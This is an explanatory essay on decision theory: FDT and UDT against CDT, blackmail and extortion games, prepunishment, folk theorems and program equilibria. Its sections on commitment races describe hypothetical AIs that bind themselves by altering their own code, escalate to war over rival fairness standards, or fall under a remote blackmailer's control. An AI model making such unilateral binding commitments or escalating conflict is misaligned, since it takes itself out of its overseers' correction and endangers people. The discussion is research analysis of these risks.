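The later theory gives B a sensible reason not to add to its losses. But if A can see that B accepts the theory, A knows that B won't punish, so A will cheat. B then does worse on average than a punisher that A can read equally well. Gauthier originally objected that acting directly on one's aim defeats that aim, and here his own theory also defeats the agent's aim. He conceded in *Assure and Threaten* that no account of an agent's reasons could guarantee that following them would always make the agent's life go as well as possible.

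### Schwarz and the $1 payment

The dispute started again when Yudkowsky and Soares proposed FDT. Wolfgang Schwarz, a decision theorist who refereed their paper for a philosophy journal, published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is an extremely good but imperfect judge of who will pay, and nothing like this will ever happen to the victim again. FDT recommends refusing, because blackmailers seldom target people who refuse. Schwarz finds this insane, since this victim is already facing the blackmailer and can't choose not to be. The same objection applies to B, which can't choose not to have been cheated. (Whether refusing is a good policy towards blackmailers in general is a separate matter.)

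Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its judgement about this case from neutral premises. Supporters of FDT usually appeal to results instead, but which agent does better depends on what is compared. If a CDT agent and an FDT agent have both just been cheated, the CDT agent does better, losing 10 instead of 13. If the comparison includes how often each gets cheated, the FDT agent does better when A is a good enough reader. Schwarz agrees that an engineer designing an agent should care about the wider comparison, but he thinks it doesn't determine what a victim should do.

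The engineer would not always choose FDT either. If someone powerful set out to punish agents for using FDT, it would be better to build something else. One commenter replied that this doesn't count against FDT, because no theory could protect its users from someone determined to punish them for using it. Schwarz also suggests changing what a CDT agent wants. If the agent were proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in, CDT would tell it to refuse to pay, and blackmailers would leave it alone too. Similarly, a CDT agent that cared more about punishing cheaters than about losing 3 would punish A without needing a new decision theory.

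The same commenter argued that the situations where FDT agents do worse are impossible if the predictor is perfect, and rarer than the other situations if it is imperfect. Schwarz answered that he had imperfect predictors in mind and that the average over a population is the wrong test. He would compare how well agents choose across a wide range of problems, regardless of how they got into them. Choosing between these tests seems to require deciding first whether to evaluate acts or policies, so the results can't settle the disputed premise for someone who doubts it.

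Schwarz also objects to what an FDT agent imagines when it considers alternatives. The agent supposes that FDT itself recommends something different, not just that it has a different disposition. In his example, a man knows that having a child would make him miserable, but believes that his father followed FDT when facing the same choice. If FDT recommended staying childless, the man would probably never have been born. He would rather exist in misery than not exist, so FDT recommends having the child. Schwarz sees no sense in which agents like this do better than CDT agents.

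FDT agents also have to suppose that a function returns an output it doesn't return, which is mathematically impossible. In ordinary logic, anything follows from an impossible premise, so B could derive both that letting A go would have encouraged cheating and that it would have prevented it. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this part of their theory is unfinished. Until someone gives a better account of such suppositions, the claim that A's prediction "would have been different" depends on informal judgement, although that judgement is fairly easy when A has run an exact copy of B.

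### MacAskill's bomb

The philosopher William MacAskill describes a more extreme case in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. It can see a live bomb in Left that will burn it to death if it takes that box, while taking Right only requires paying a small fee. A long-dead predictor put the bomb in Left because she expected the agent to take Right. If she had expected it to take Left, she would have kept that box empty. She makes only one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. The agent is the last person in the universe, so its choice can't influence anyone else.

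FDT recommends taking Left. Call the small cost k and the loss from burning to death D. An agent whose policy is to take Right even when it sees a bomb in Left will almost certainly lose k. An agent whose policy is to take Left loses D only when the predictor makes a mistake, for an expected loss of D/10²⁴. By this calculation, taking Left is the better policy unless D is more than 10²⁴ times as large as k, but an agent that can already see the bomb knows that taking Left will kill it.

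According to *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill objects that FDT violates "guaranteed payoffs", the principle that an agent who knows for certain what each option will bring should choose the best one. Defenders of FDT reply that the case only makes sense because of earlier uncertainty. With a perfect predictor, an agent that takes Left would never see a bomb there. With a nearly perfect one, almost every such agent finds the box empty and pays nothing. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* traces the disagreement to subjunctive dependence, the logical link between the agent's choice and the predictor's forecast. A critic can accept that link and still object that this agent can see the bomb and is free to avoid it.

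Some defenders add, much as Yudkowsky did for B in the cheating game, that an agent that sees the bomb may exist only in the predictor's simulation. If so, taking Left would cause the predictor to leave the real box empty, which is an ordinary causal reason to take it. But this works only if the simulated agent cares what happens to the real one, and a purely selfish agent might not. Schwarz answered a similar suggestion about his blackmail victim by saying that the victim is sure he is real, and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical. The suggestion also has little force when predictions come from cruder evidence. A driver who judges a hitchhiker by his face isn't simulating him, so there is no copy that the hitchhiker might turn out to be.

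Anyone who really saw the bomb should probably doubt the stated error rate before trusting the calculation. B's position is less unusual, and B loses another 3 by following through, not its life. MacAskill's case is strong evidence that people don't accept acting on the best policy as a universal rule, but weaker evidence about modest punishments, which people may find quite reasonable to carry out.

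### A theory of commitment

Some people who like FDT's recommendations have suggested that its supporters and critics are answering different questions. They propose that decision theory is about which choice is rational, while FDT and UDT belong to a separate theory of commitment, about what an agent should bind its future self to do. An agent can make one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to commit to earlier, without listing every situation in advance.

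This lets B agree with Lewis that punishing A is irrational as a choice made after the cheating, and still punish A because B has bound itself and A's prediction depended on that. B doesn't have to claim that punishing A changes the past, or that a merely possible version of B will benefit. Similarly, someone facing MacAskill's bomb might take Left out of loyalty to a commitment while regretting the predictor's very unlikely mistake.

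But the agent must be able to bind itself, which brings back Kavka's difficulty about forming an intention by pledging. People sometimes get up early because they resolved to the night before. Nearly everyone would probably break a similar resolution if keeping it meant burning to death, though that is an empirical question about human psychology. An agent that could rewrite its own decision procedure could bind itself more easily.

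The proposal also differs from UDT when the prediction came before the commitment, since a commitment can't cause an earlier prediction. This is a difference in principle, though a defender of the proposal may be right that hardly anyone has been modeling people closely enough for it to matter in their case.

### When the penalty comes first

Prepunishment is punishment for a predicted offence that hasn't happened yet. It puts the target in B's position in the cheating game. The punisher has already acted on a prediction, and the target must decide whether to give something up to follow a policy that can no longer help.

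Take an offence worth 5 to the offender and a penalty that costs 10. The punisher predicts perfectly and punishes only people who will go on to offend. A person can respond to having been punished, or not, in four ways:

| Policy | What the predictor does | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Never offend | Doesn't punish | 0 |
| Offend only if already punished | Can be right either way; suppose it tosses a coin | −2.5 |
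| Always offend | Punishes | −5 |
| Offend only if not punished | Can't be right either way | No consistent result |

A CDT agent always offends, because by the time it chooses, it has either escaped the penalty or already suffered it. A UDT agent never offends, even after it has been punished and could collect 5 with no further penalty. If it were prepared to offend after being punished, the predictor could punish it and turn out to be right.

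Newcomb's problem has the same structure when both boxes are transparent. An agent can see that the large box is empty, so taking only that box will get it nothing. UDT still recommends leaving the $1,000, because a predictor who knows the agent would do this even when the large box is empty can't leave that box empty without making a wrong prediction.

When LessWrong users discussed prepunishment, one of them accepted that you should want to be someone who would leave the $1,000, but denied that leaving it is rational once you are looking at an empty box. This user argued that you could only be in that position because you failed to be that kind of person earlier, and that you may as well take the money now. In the same way, someone already punished should commit the crime, while recognizing that a perfectly rational person would never have been punished. Others thought that people get empty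 boxes because they reason this way. Users also disagreed about whether the problem was well defined, because if someone takes one box when the large one is full and both when it is empty, the predictor will be right whatever it does. The coin toss in the table is one proposed way to fix this.

With an imperfect predictor, innocent people sometimes get punished. If it is wrong one time in ten, someone who never offends loses 1 on average and someone who always offends loses 4. A UDT agent may therefore refrain from offending even after being punished by mistake. But if the predictor forecasts only what people would do if left unpunished, their behaviour after a punishment has no bearing on the forecast, and a UDT agent punished by mistake has no acausal reason to refrain.

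Greene's *The Consequentialist Problem with Prepunishment* argues that ordinary people wouldn't respond to threats of punishment before an offence as they do to threats of punishment afterwards. He imagines a company that lets employees collect their own pay from a vault on Friday. On Monday, it fires anyone it predicts would steal. An employee who reaches the vault knows they have already escaped being fired, so even someone who would never risk a later penalty has no reason not to take extra. The company can foresee this and fires that employee on Monday.

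Greene calls people "grudgingly compliant" if they obey the law only because they fear punishment. The threat of a later penalty keeps them from offending. If prepunishment replaced that penalty, the authorities would predict that these people would offend and would punish them along with those whom no threat deters. They could avoid this only by losing the wish to offend or by binding themselves beforehand not to. Greene suggests that the authorities could wait to make a prediction until a suspect takes a substantial step, such as buying a gun. People could then avoid punishment by not buying one.

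He also compares systems that use both kinds of punishment. If the authorities catch 80% of would-be thieves before the crime and 10% of the rest afterwards, they punish 82% in total (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1). Reversing the two rates gives the same total. But a thief who has reached the vault faces only a 10% risk of punishment under the first system and an 80% risk under the second, which would deter many more people.

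Kaiserman argues in *What's Wrong with Prepunishment?* that prepunishment can still deter people at an earlier stage. Suppose that 40% of murderers can be caught afterwards, another 20% only beforehand, and the remaining 40% not at all. Prepunishing the second group raises a future murderer's chance of punishment from 40% to 60%. This gives people more reason to avoid conspiracies or violent company long before they are ready to kill anyone.

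Someone who is about to pull the trigger and hasn't been punished knows they aren't in the middle group. Their chance of later punishment is then 40/80, or 50%, which is still higher than the original 40%. Kaiserman points out that the police could produce this last effect without punishing anybody, by sending a letter to everyone in the middle group. A person who hadn't received one would make the same calculation.

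Greene notes that FDT and some related theories imply that a rational person would be deterred even in the vault. A threat of prepunishment could therefore deter UDT agents very effectively, while CDT agents who hadn't bound themselves to refrain would mostly suffer the penalties without being deterred.

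## When should the other side ignore the threat?

The threat of prepunishment works on UDT agents because they take the authorities' policy as given and adapt to it. An agent that always adapted would be easy to exploit, since anyone could adopt a policy of hurting it unless it handed something over. But an agent that never adapted could cheat B in Hanson's game and dismiss the coming punishment as blackmail. Most discussion of when to adapt has used the example of a blackmailer and his victim.

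### The baron and the countess

Stuart Armstrong's *The Blackmail Equation* (2010) describes a model that Yudkowsky presented at a workshop on decision theory. A baron and a countess have had an affair, and each would lose 100 if it came out. The countess first decides whether to pay the baron 10. He then decides whether to reveal the affair. The baron's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Countess pays | Countess doesn't pay |
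|---|---|---|
| Baron reveals | −90, −110 | −100, −100 |
| Baron keeps silent | 10, −10 | 0, 0 |

Revealing the affair costs the baron 100 whatever the countess has done. A CDT baron who hasn't bound himself therefore keeps silent, and a countess who knows this pays nothing. To get any money he needs a policy that she can predict. He has four to choose from, which Armstrong calls tactics:

| Baron's tactic | If she pays | If she doesn't | Her best reply | Result |
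|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-blackmail | Reveals | Keeps silent | Don't pay | 0, 0 |
| Blabbermouth | Reveals | Reveals | Don't pay | −100, −100 |
| Not-a-word | Keeps silent | Keeps silent | Don't pay | 0, 0 |
| Blackmail | Keeps silent | Reveals | Pay | 10, −10 |

The baron considers each tactic, assuming the countess knows which one he has adopted. If he adopts blackmail, she loses 10 by paying and 100 by refusing, so she pays. No other tactic gets him more than 0, so he chooses blackmail, and the result is (10, −10).

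He never has to reveal anything, so it doesn't matter how much revealing would hurt him. Armstrong points out that the baron could add that he will burn down his palace, or even switch on a hostile AI, and the result would be the same as long as the countess believed him. (If she might misjudge him, the cost matters again, as it did for B.)

All this depends on the countess treating the baron's tactic as a fixed fact. Armstrong writes the two characters as short programs. The baron's program runs the countess's program once for each tactic and keeps the one that gives him the best outcome. Her program runs his to find his chosen tactic, then picks the better of her two acts. It doesn't work out which tactic he would have chosen if she had been a different sort of person. Yudkowsky called the baron's position a "superior epistemic vantage". Omega has the same advantage in Newcomb's problem,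 where the agent takes Omega's rule for filling the boxes as given and only decides which boxes to take.

An early version of the post made the countess's position sound inescapable, and Yudkowsky objected in the comments. The model shows only that blackmail works on a countess designed in a particular way. The countess could also decide not to pay, whatever the baron does.

### The case for refusing

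Suppose the countess chooses a policy too. She can pay whenever the baron threatens her, or never pay. The baron can threaten everyone, only people who would pay, or nobody. He carries out any threat that fails.

| | Countess pays if he threatens | Countess never pays |
|---|---|---|
| Baron threatens everyone | 10, −10 | −100, −100 |
| Baron threatens only payers | 10, −10 | 0, 0 |
| Baron threatens nobody | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

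If the baron threatens only people who would pay, the countess gets 0 if she is someone who never pays and −10 if she is someone who does. Supporters of these theories therefore claim that their agents refuse to give in to extortion, meaning a threat made only to extract a concession. Yudkowsky and Soares count this among the advantages of FDT. One of Armstrong's commenters noted that Parfit took a similar view in *Reasons and Persons*, favouring people who ignore threats and keep promises in a world where people can see each other's dispositions. Schwarz says that decision theorists have traditionally seen blackmail as a situation where it would be better to be irrational, as it was for the man who took Parfit's drug.

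The countess should refuse to pay if the baron is accurate enough at predicting whether she would. Let r be the probability that he predicts correctly. If her policy is to refuse, he threatens her only when he predicts wrongly, so she expects to lose 100(1 − r). If her policy is to pay, he threatens her only when he predicts correctly, so she expects to lose 10r. Refusing is better when r is above 10/11, or about 0.91. In general, if the threatened harm is H and the demand is d, refusing is better when r is above H/(H + d).

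Under this formula, refusal looks much worse when the demand is small. Schwarz's victim could escape ruin by paying $1. If avoiding ruin is worth $1,000,000 to him, refusing is the better policy only if blackmailers misjudge fewer than about one person in a million. Supporters of FDT can say that Schwarz's blackmailer is that accurate, but hardly any real blackmailers are.

A second difficulty is that some people make threats without considering whether they will work. Commenters under Armstrong's post described such a blackmailer as a random jumble of wires. Let q be the share of potential blackmailers who do this, and suppose the rest predict the countess's policy perfectly. She then loses 100q on average if her policy is to refuse, and 10 if it is to pay, because everyone threatens a countess who pays. Refusing is better only if q is below 10%.

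She also shouldn't ignore every policy that depends on what she does. Someone who ignored Omega's rule in Newcomb's problem would take both boxes and lose the million. At the workshop, Yudkowsky summarized the rule as "respond to offers, not to threats". *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025) quotes a later argument of his for it. A rational agent should never do worse than a rock, he argues, because it can always behave like one. A rock can't accept a good trade, so an agent gains from being able to respond to offers, but it gains nothing from being able to respond to threats. Yudkowsky makes an exception for opponents that want to punish particular ways of making decisions and will accept a loss to do so.

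### The same argument for the baron

The baron can reason in the same way about never backing down. Suppose his policy is to threaten the countess whatever she is like and to carry out the threat if she refuses. Suppose also that she pays if she recognizes this policy, which she does with probability s, and otherwise takes it for a bluff and refuses. He expects

10s − 100(1 − s),

which is positive when s is above 10/11. That is exactly the accuracy that made refusal worthwhile for her. Someone who reads the other side well has reason to give way, and someone whom the other side reads well has reason to be stubborn. If both read each other perfectly, the figures favour stubbornness for both, and each loses 100.

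The comparison with a rock doesn't separate the baron from the countess either. A rock marked "never pay" does well against a thoughtful baron, and one marked "always threaten" does well against a thoughtful countess. Her refusal also has the same form as his threat, since he demands that she pay, she demands that he leave her alone, and each says that otherwise they will both lose 100.

Some people try to prove that a UDT agent would not refuse every threat from another UDT agent. They argue that if UDT recommended that the countess always refuse, it would also recommend that the baron always persist, because their positions are symmetrical. Both would then lose 100, so UDT can't recommend always refusing.

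That proof needs the two choices to be logically dependent, and similar roles aren't enough to make them so. The countess's decision about paying isn't the same computation as the baron's decision about threatening, even if both follow UDT. Exact copies who chose a policy for both roles before learning which they would play could avoid the combination of always threatening and never paying. But these payoffs don't determine which policy they should choose instead. If they always threatened and always paid, each would gain 10 half the time and lose 10 half the time, which averages to 0, the same as if nobody made threats. Peace would be better only if making threats had some extra downside or there were a risk of a mistake.

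The objection shows that the good result from refusing came from assuming a baron who adapts to the countess, just as his 10 came from assuming a countess who adapts to him. It doesn't show that refusing is wrong. A comment in *An argument against indirect normativity*, apparently by Yudkowsky, concedes that nobody yet knows how to describe a "no-blackmail equilibrium", in which threats of this kind wouldn't pay, and warns that without one, a distant blackmailer might be able to take control of an AI.

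The payoffs don't determine whether the baron or the countess is the blackmailer. One commenter pointed out that exposure would hurt him as much as her, so she could pay him and then blackmail him in turn, and the money could go back and forth forever.

### Why neither can simply go first

Another commenter wrote, "Who precommits first wins." If the baron commits to his threat first, the countess gains nothing by later committing to refuse, because he will carry it out anyway. If she publicly commits to refusing before he makes any threat, he has no reason to make one.

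But it isn't clear what "first" means for agents that predict each other. A third commenter replied that an agent's source code already determines how it will respond to a threat. If the countess was built to refuse, that was true before she had heard of the baron, even if she only works it out after he writes to her. If he could read her code, he should have known she would refuse. His code likewise already determines how he will act, and it makes no difference which program is older.

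More reasoning doesn't settle who should give in either. If each program runs the other to find out what it will do, neither finishes, so at least one has to stop modeling and choose. Armstrong argues that two agents can't both have the superior vantage, because each would have to be right that the other was treating its policy as fixed and adjusting to it. The countess could commit to revealing the affair herself if she is blackmailed, and her blackmailer could commit to blackmailing her regardless. One reader called this a "precommitment arms race".

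Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) describes this as a general danger. Kokotajlo calls agents both bullies and cowards if they choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care whether someone's past malice created their present options. These agents threaten anyone who might give in without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats unless they are worried about their reputations. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses, such an agent wants to throw its steering wheel out of the window before the other driver does, but they crash if both do this at once.

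In Kokotajlo's view, clock time is only a metaphor here. Each agent learns about others in its own order and makes choices as it goes. It gains an advantage by making a commitment before it has learned about the other's. An agent that others might predict is under pressure to commit early, because whoever predicts it may already be responding to what it has decided. Becoming updateless amounts to making many commitments at once, and a real agent has to do it before it has thought through all the consequences.

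Suppose two AIs each resolve early on to fight anyone who bullies them, but define bullying differently. The first counts it as bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The second prefers the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for. These standards often agree, but they differ if the AIs have 10 units to divide and the second can use all 10 while the first can use only 5. The Nash solution then gives them 5 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the second AI 6.67 and the first 3.33, so that each gets two thirds of its maximum. If each demands what its own standard gives it, their demands add up to 11.67 units. Each regards the other as a bully, and Kokotajlo imagines such a pair locked into all-out war.

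Kokotajlo argues that even a clever AI might commit too early. Every agent would benefit if they all learned more before committing, but each one benefits from committing before the others. Agents may therefore make their most important commitments when they know the least. He adds that an AI might bind itself by changing its own code, which people can't do, and that its reputation might restrain it less than a person's does. When Kokotajlo first read about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he is now glad that he couldn't really commit to it.

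He doesn't claim disaster is the likely outcome, and the AIs in his example respond to a modest disagreement in an extreme way. They could have resolved to walk away from an unfair deal instead. They would have lost the 10 units but not started a war.

### Giving in some of the time

A countess can discourage blackmail without refusing every time. If she pays 90% of the time, the baron expects 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1 from threatening her, so a baron who can read her policy leaves her alone. If a jumble of wires threatens her anyway, she loses 19 on average, instead of the 100 she would lose by refusing outright. If all other blackmailers read her policy perfectly, paying 90% of the time is better than always paying as long as fewer than about 53% of blackmailers threaten indiscriminately. Always refusing is better than always paying only if that share is below 10%.

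The same method can make a dispute about fairness less damaging. If the second AI demands 6.67 units and the first thinks 5 would be fair, the first can accept with a probability slightly below 75%. The second then expects slightly less than 5 and would have done better to ask for 5. They still reach a deal about three times out of four, and when they don't, they lose the 10 units but don't go to war.

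To use this method, the countess has to know how much the baron would lose by exposing her. If he would lose only 20, blackmail would be profitable even with a 90% chance of payment, and she would have to pay less than two thirds of the time to deter him. The baron can also try to be the stubborn one again, by threatening her so reliably that she would do better to pay every time. Randomizing reduces the harm from a clash, but it doesn't settle which of them adapts to the other.

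Agents that follow the same theory can still clash because they start from different beliefs, or priors. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* argues that no rule for when to respond to information about other agents works for all priors. Each agent has to decide this before it knows whether learning will help or hurt its position, so agents with different priors may decide differently. The essay also says its author had seen no convincing argument that most superintelligent AIs would arrive at compatible beliefs or standards of fairness.

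In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI means artificial superintelligence) argued more hopefully that an agent could easily resist acausal influence by not simulating the other side until it had made its own commitment. This would remove the baron's advantage, because his policy can't sway a countess who hasn't looked at it. But if he is equally careful, they both commit without seeing the other's policy, like the drivers throwing away their steering wheels. Within days the author reported a potentially fatal flaw and claimed only that the solution could keep a slight overlap between two sides' commitments from escalating into disaster.

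Others have looked for ways to make failure less harmful. In April 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on conflict between AI systems, published a research agenda on "safe Pareto improvements". These are changes to how agents bargain that leave each at least as well off as before, however the bargaining turns out. For example, the baron and the countess might agree to treat burning a worthless token exactly as they would have treated exposure. He would be as likely to get his money as before, but if she refused, they would lose a token instead of their reputations. This requires some trust that the baron won't go back to the original threat when the substitute fails.

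### Punishment or extortion?

B's policy in the cheating game looks like the baron's, because B will hurt both players unless A gives up a gain of 5. A could call this blackmail and cheat anyway, on the principle that one should ignore blackmail. B needs a test that distinguishes the two cases, and any such test has to compare what happens with some baseline.

Armstrong's story has a third character who is useful here. The countess's brother, an archduke, threatens to shoot the baron if he blackmails her. Suppose the archduke would rather not shoot anyone. Four tests classify the three threats as follows:

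| Test for extortion | Baseline | Baron's threat to the countess | B's threat to A | Archduke's threat to the baron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would the threatener drop the threat if sure that the target would never yield? | An unyielding target | Extortion | Extortion | Extortion |
| Is the target worse off than if the threatener didn't exist? | No threatener | Extortion | Punishment | Extortion |
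| Is the target worse off than if the threatener couldn't retaliate? | A powerless threatener | Extortion | Extortion | Extortion |
| Does the threatener lack a right to make this demand by this means? | What each party is entitled to | Extortion | Punishment | Punishment |

The result for B in the first row follows from Dai's point that B wouldn't adopt a policy of punishing an A that was going to cheat no matter what. The baron likewise wouldn't threaten a countess who was sure to refuse, since he and B use threats only to change what someone does. So by asking what B would do to an unyielding target, A can learn that it would gain from a reputation for stubbornness (5 instead of 0), but not whether it has wronged B.

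This test also excuses the baron if he makes himself into someone who carries out threats regardless. One of Armstrong's commenters tried to fix this by having the countess give in only to irrational blackmailers who were "never deliberately modified into such by anyone". She would then need to know how the baron became who he is, which may be harder to find out than how he will behave.

Asking whether the target would be better off without the threatener does separate B from the baron. If B didn't exist, A would have nobody to cheat and would get 0. A can still get 0 by leaving B alone, so B's policy doesn't force A to do worse than it would without B. The countess would also get 0 without the baron, but under his policy she gets −10 at best.

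The baron would get 10 from the countess if the archduke didn't exist, but gets 0 because he does, so this test wrongly counts the archduke's protection of his sister as extortion. It would also count police officers who deter a thief as extortionists, since the thief would still have people to rob if the police didn't exist. The baseline could leave out both the protector and the person protected, but then someone has to decide which people a threat is protecting.

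The answer also depends on whether the baseline removes the threatener or only the threatener's power to retaliate. If B is present but powerless, A cheats it and gains 5. Compared with that, B's policy leaves A 5 worse off and looks like extortion. Someone who thinks A should not gain from B will reject this baseline, but that objection relies on a view about what A is entitled to.

The law often relies on such views openly. Herring (2020), in *Criminal Law*, discusses a gardener who borrows his employer's bicycle and won't return it, so the employer threatens not to pay his salary until he does. Herring concludes that she apparently hasn't committed blackmail, because she is entitled to ask for the bicycle and believes her demand and her way of enforcing it are warranted. On similar grounds, B may demand that A not cheat it, but the baron may not demand the countess's money. Because the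 test also covers how a demand is enforced, B could fail it by answering a small theft with ruinous retaliation, even though its demand is fair.

Entitlements can be unclear even when the parties have a contract. In *Semi open thread blackmail*, one agent agrees to make a car for another for £100, but the contract doesn't specify the colour. Black paint costs £1 and green costs £150. The buyer much prefers black but didn't think to say so, since no sensible maker would choose green. Suppose the maker then demands another £20, threatening to use green paint otherwise. The contract allows him to choose green, so by its terms he is offering to sell a favour. But judged by what they both expected, he is threatening to waste £149 to get £20 out of the buyer. If she values the car highly enough, she may still be better off paying him than if he had never existed.

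An A that ignores only extortion can avoid conflict with a B that punishes only wrongs, provided they agree on what counts as extortion and what counts as a wrong. A then leaves B alone, and both get 0. But suppose A compares B's threat with a world where B is powerless, while B compares it with a world where B doesn't exist. A may then cheat on principle because it considers the threat extortion, B punishes the cheating on principle because it considers it a wrong, and they end up with −5 and −13.

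## Can punishment also hold bad outcomes in place?

Threats can protect B from being cheated, but they can also enforce almost any other arrangement the players expect, including one that leaves all of them much worse off than necessary. Game theorists first showed this for games that the same players play repeatedly.

### The folk theorem

Take the Prisoner's Dilemma again, where each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Suppose that after each round there is a probability δ of another, and that each player cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever.

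Someone who keeps cooperating expects 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ). Someone who defects gets 3 now and 1 in every later round, for a total of 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when δ is 1/2 or more.

The folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew it in the 1950s before anyone had published it, extends this to other games. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, give a version for players who care somewhat less about later rounds. If the players are patient enough, an infinitely repeated game has a Nash equilibrium for every feasible set of average payoffs that gives each player more than its minimax payoff. Payoffs are feasible if some mixture of the game's outcomes would produce them. A player's minimax payoff is the most it can secure when the others do whatever hurts it most. In the Prisoner's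 Dilemma this is 1, because a player can always defect and the worst the other can do is defect too.

In the proof, everyone plays their part in the chosen arrangement until one player departs from it. The others then hold that player to its minimax payoff forever. A patient player loses more from this punishment than it could gain by departing.

The chosen arrangement need not be fair. Suppose Row always cooperates, while Column repeatedly cooperates for two rounds and defects in the third. Row averages 4/3 and Column averages 7/3. Row would prefer full cooperation, but if it protests by defecting, both defect from then on and Row averages 1. For patient players, the unequal arrangement is an equilibrium, as is full cooperation.

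Punishing someone forever may hurt the punishers so much that they would rather stop, which was B's difficulty after A cheated. Fudenberg and Maskin describe an earlier solution for players who don't discount the future at all. The others punish an offender only long enough to cancel the gain from cheating, then return to the arrangement. Anyone who doesn't join in is punished next, then anyone who doesn't punish *that* player, and so on. If players discount the future, each punishment may have to be harsher than the last, and eventually no harsher one is available. Fudenberg and Maskin's own solution therefore rewards players who have done their share of punishing. With three or more players, this works if payoffs can vary independently enough to reward one player without rewarding another. Their result for two players doesn't need this condition.

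Either method gives even a CDT agent a reason to carry out a costly punishment, since it would do worse later by refusing.

A known last round normally stops punishment from sustaining these outcomes, just as it undermines reputation. But Fudenberg and Maskin show that a long game with a fixed end can come close to any of them if there is a small chance that a player is irrational in the right way. The kind of irrationality determines which outcome the game approaches.

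### Programs that read each other

Players can get much the same range of outcomes from a single round if they can read each other's programs. In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), each player writes a program, and a computer runs them all. Each program is also a file, so the other programs can read its text. In Tennenholtz's example, two programmers each decide whether to open their disk space to public use. Each does best if only the other opens theirs, so they face a Prisoner's Dilemma.

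Suppose both submit this program:

*If the other program's text is the same as mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each programmer gets 2. If one programmer submits anything else, the texts differ and the other programmer's program defects. The programmer who switched then gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. The programs only compare texts and never run each other, which avoids the endless modeling that troubled the baron and the countess.

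Tennenholtz extends the idea to any game with a finite number of players and moves. Everyone submits the same program, which contains each player's part in the agreed outcome and a list of punishments. If player 3 submits a different program, the others detect this and hold player 3 to its minimax payoff in the same round. Any feasible outcome that gives each player at least its minimax payoff can be an equilibrium.

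Nobody has to threaten the punishers here, because a programmer can't take the program back once it is running. A UDT agent that others can read is similar, since it won't abandon its policy either.

Cooperation between copy-only programs breaks easily. If one programmer writes the same rule with an extra space, the texts no longer match and both programs defect. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle" and study programs that simulate each other instead, so that two programs that act alike get the same treatment. Such programs need a way to stop simulating each other. For example, each could cooperate without running a simulation one time in a hundred, and otherwise copy what the other would do against it. The chain of simulations then ends after about a hundred steps on average, and both programs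 cooperate.

### The hot room

Jessica Taylor's *Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems* (jessicata, 2023) describes an arrangement that, unlike the examples so far, benefits nobody. A hundred prisoners sit in cages, and their bodies repair themselves, so they can't escape by dying. Each has a dial that goes from 30 to 100, and the temperature in Celsius is the average of the dials. Every prisoner wants the temperature as low as possible, but they all keep their dials at 99.

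They do this because of a rule about what to expect. The expected setting is normally 99. If anyone goes below the expected setting in one round, it becomes 100 for the next round, and it returns to 99 once a round passes without a breach. Here is what one prisoner can achieve if the other 99 follow the rule:

| What the prisoner does | Temperature this round | Next round | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
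| Keeps to 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Sets 30 once, then follows the rule | 98.31 | 100 | 99 |
| Sets 30 and leaves it there | 98.31 | 99.3 | 99.3 |

Lowering the dial once makes the room 0.69 degrees cooler in that round and 1 degree hotter in the next, a net increase of 0.31 degrees over the two rounds. This is worth doing only for someone who cares less than 69% as much about the next round as about this one. Keeping the dial at 30 makes every round after the first 0.3 degrees hotter than if the dial had never been lowered.

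The prisoners also dislike the round at 100, but one who set 30 during it would cool the room by only 0.7 degrees. This would count as a new breach, so the next round would be at 100 instead of 99, a degree hotter. Each prisoner therefore has reason to join in the punishment as long as they give the next round at least 70% of the weight of the present one. The equilibrium is then subgame perfect, which B's policy of punishing was not.

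With Tennenholtz's programs, the prisoners could get stuck at 99 degrees in a single round. Suppose each submits a program that sets the dial to 99 if all the others are exact copies of it, and to 100 if not. If one prisoner submits a different program, the best it can do is set 30, which leaves the room at 99.3 degrees instead of 99. If the prisoners couldn't read each other's programs and played only once, they would all choose 30.

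Taylor's readers objected that the arrangement would soon collapse. If two prisoners left their dials at 30, the temperature would be 98.6 even while everyone else was punishing them, still better than 99. A strong Nash equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which no group can gain by changing policy together. Everyone choosing 30 meets this standard, but everyone choosing 99 doesn't. Many games, including a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, have no strong Nash equilibrium.

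The objection is also weaker in less extreme cases. If the prisoners expected 80 degrees instead of 99 and punished breaches in the same way, 29 of them would have to hold out at 30 to make the room cooler than 80. A moderately bad norm can be harder to break than a terrible one because there is a bigger gap between complying and being punished.

Real prisoners would also learn from what they saw. Someone who has set 30 once may well do it again, and others might join in. One of Taylor's characters admits that ordinary equilibrium analysis leaves this out. A LessWrong reader later simulated simple learners that mostly repeated their last strategy and sometimes switched, usually to one that had done better. In all ten runs, everyone ended up at 30. But these learners started with random strategies, so the simulation shows only that a group is unlikely to end up in the bad equilibrium from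 a random start, not that a group already in it would get out.

Another reader offered honour killings as a real example. Parents may kill their own child partly because they expect others to punish them if they don't. People can sometimes leave such a community, which limits how badly it can treat them. Taylor's prisoners can't leave, so the only limit on their suffering is how much one prisoner can reduce it with a single dial.

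### More punishment, more equilibria

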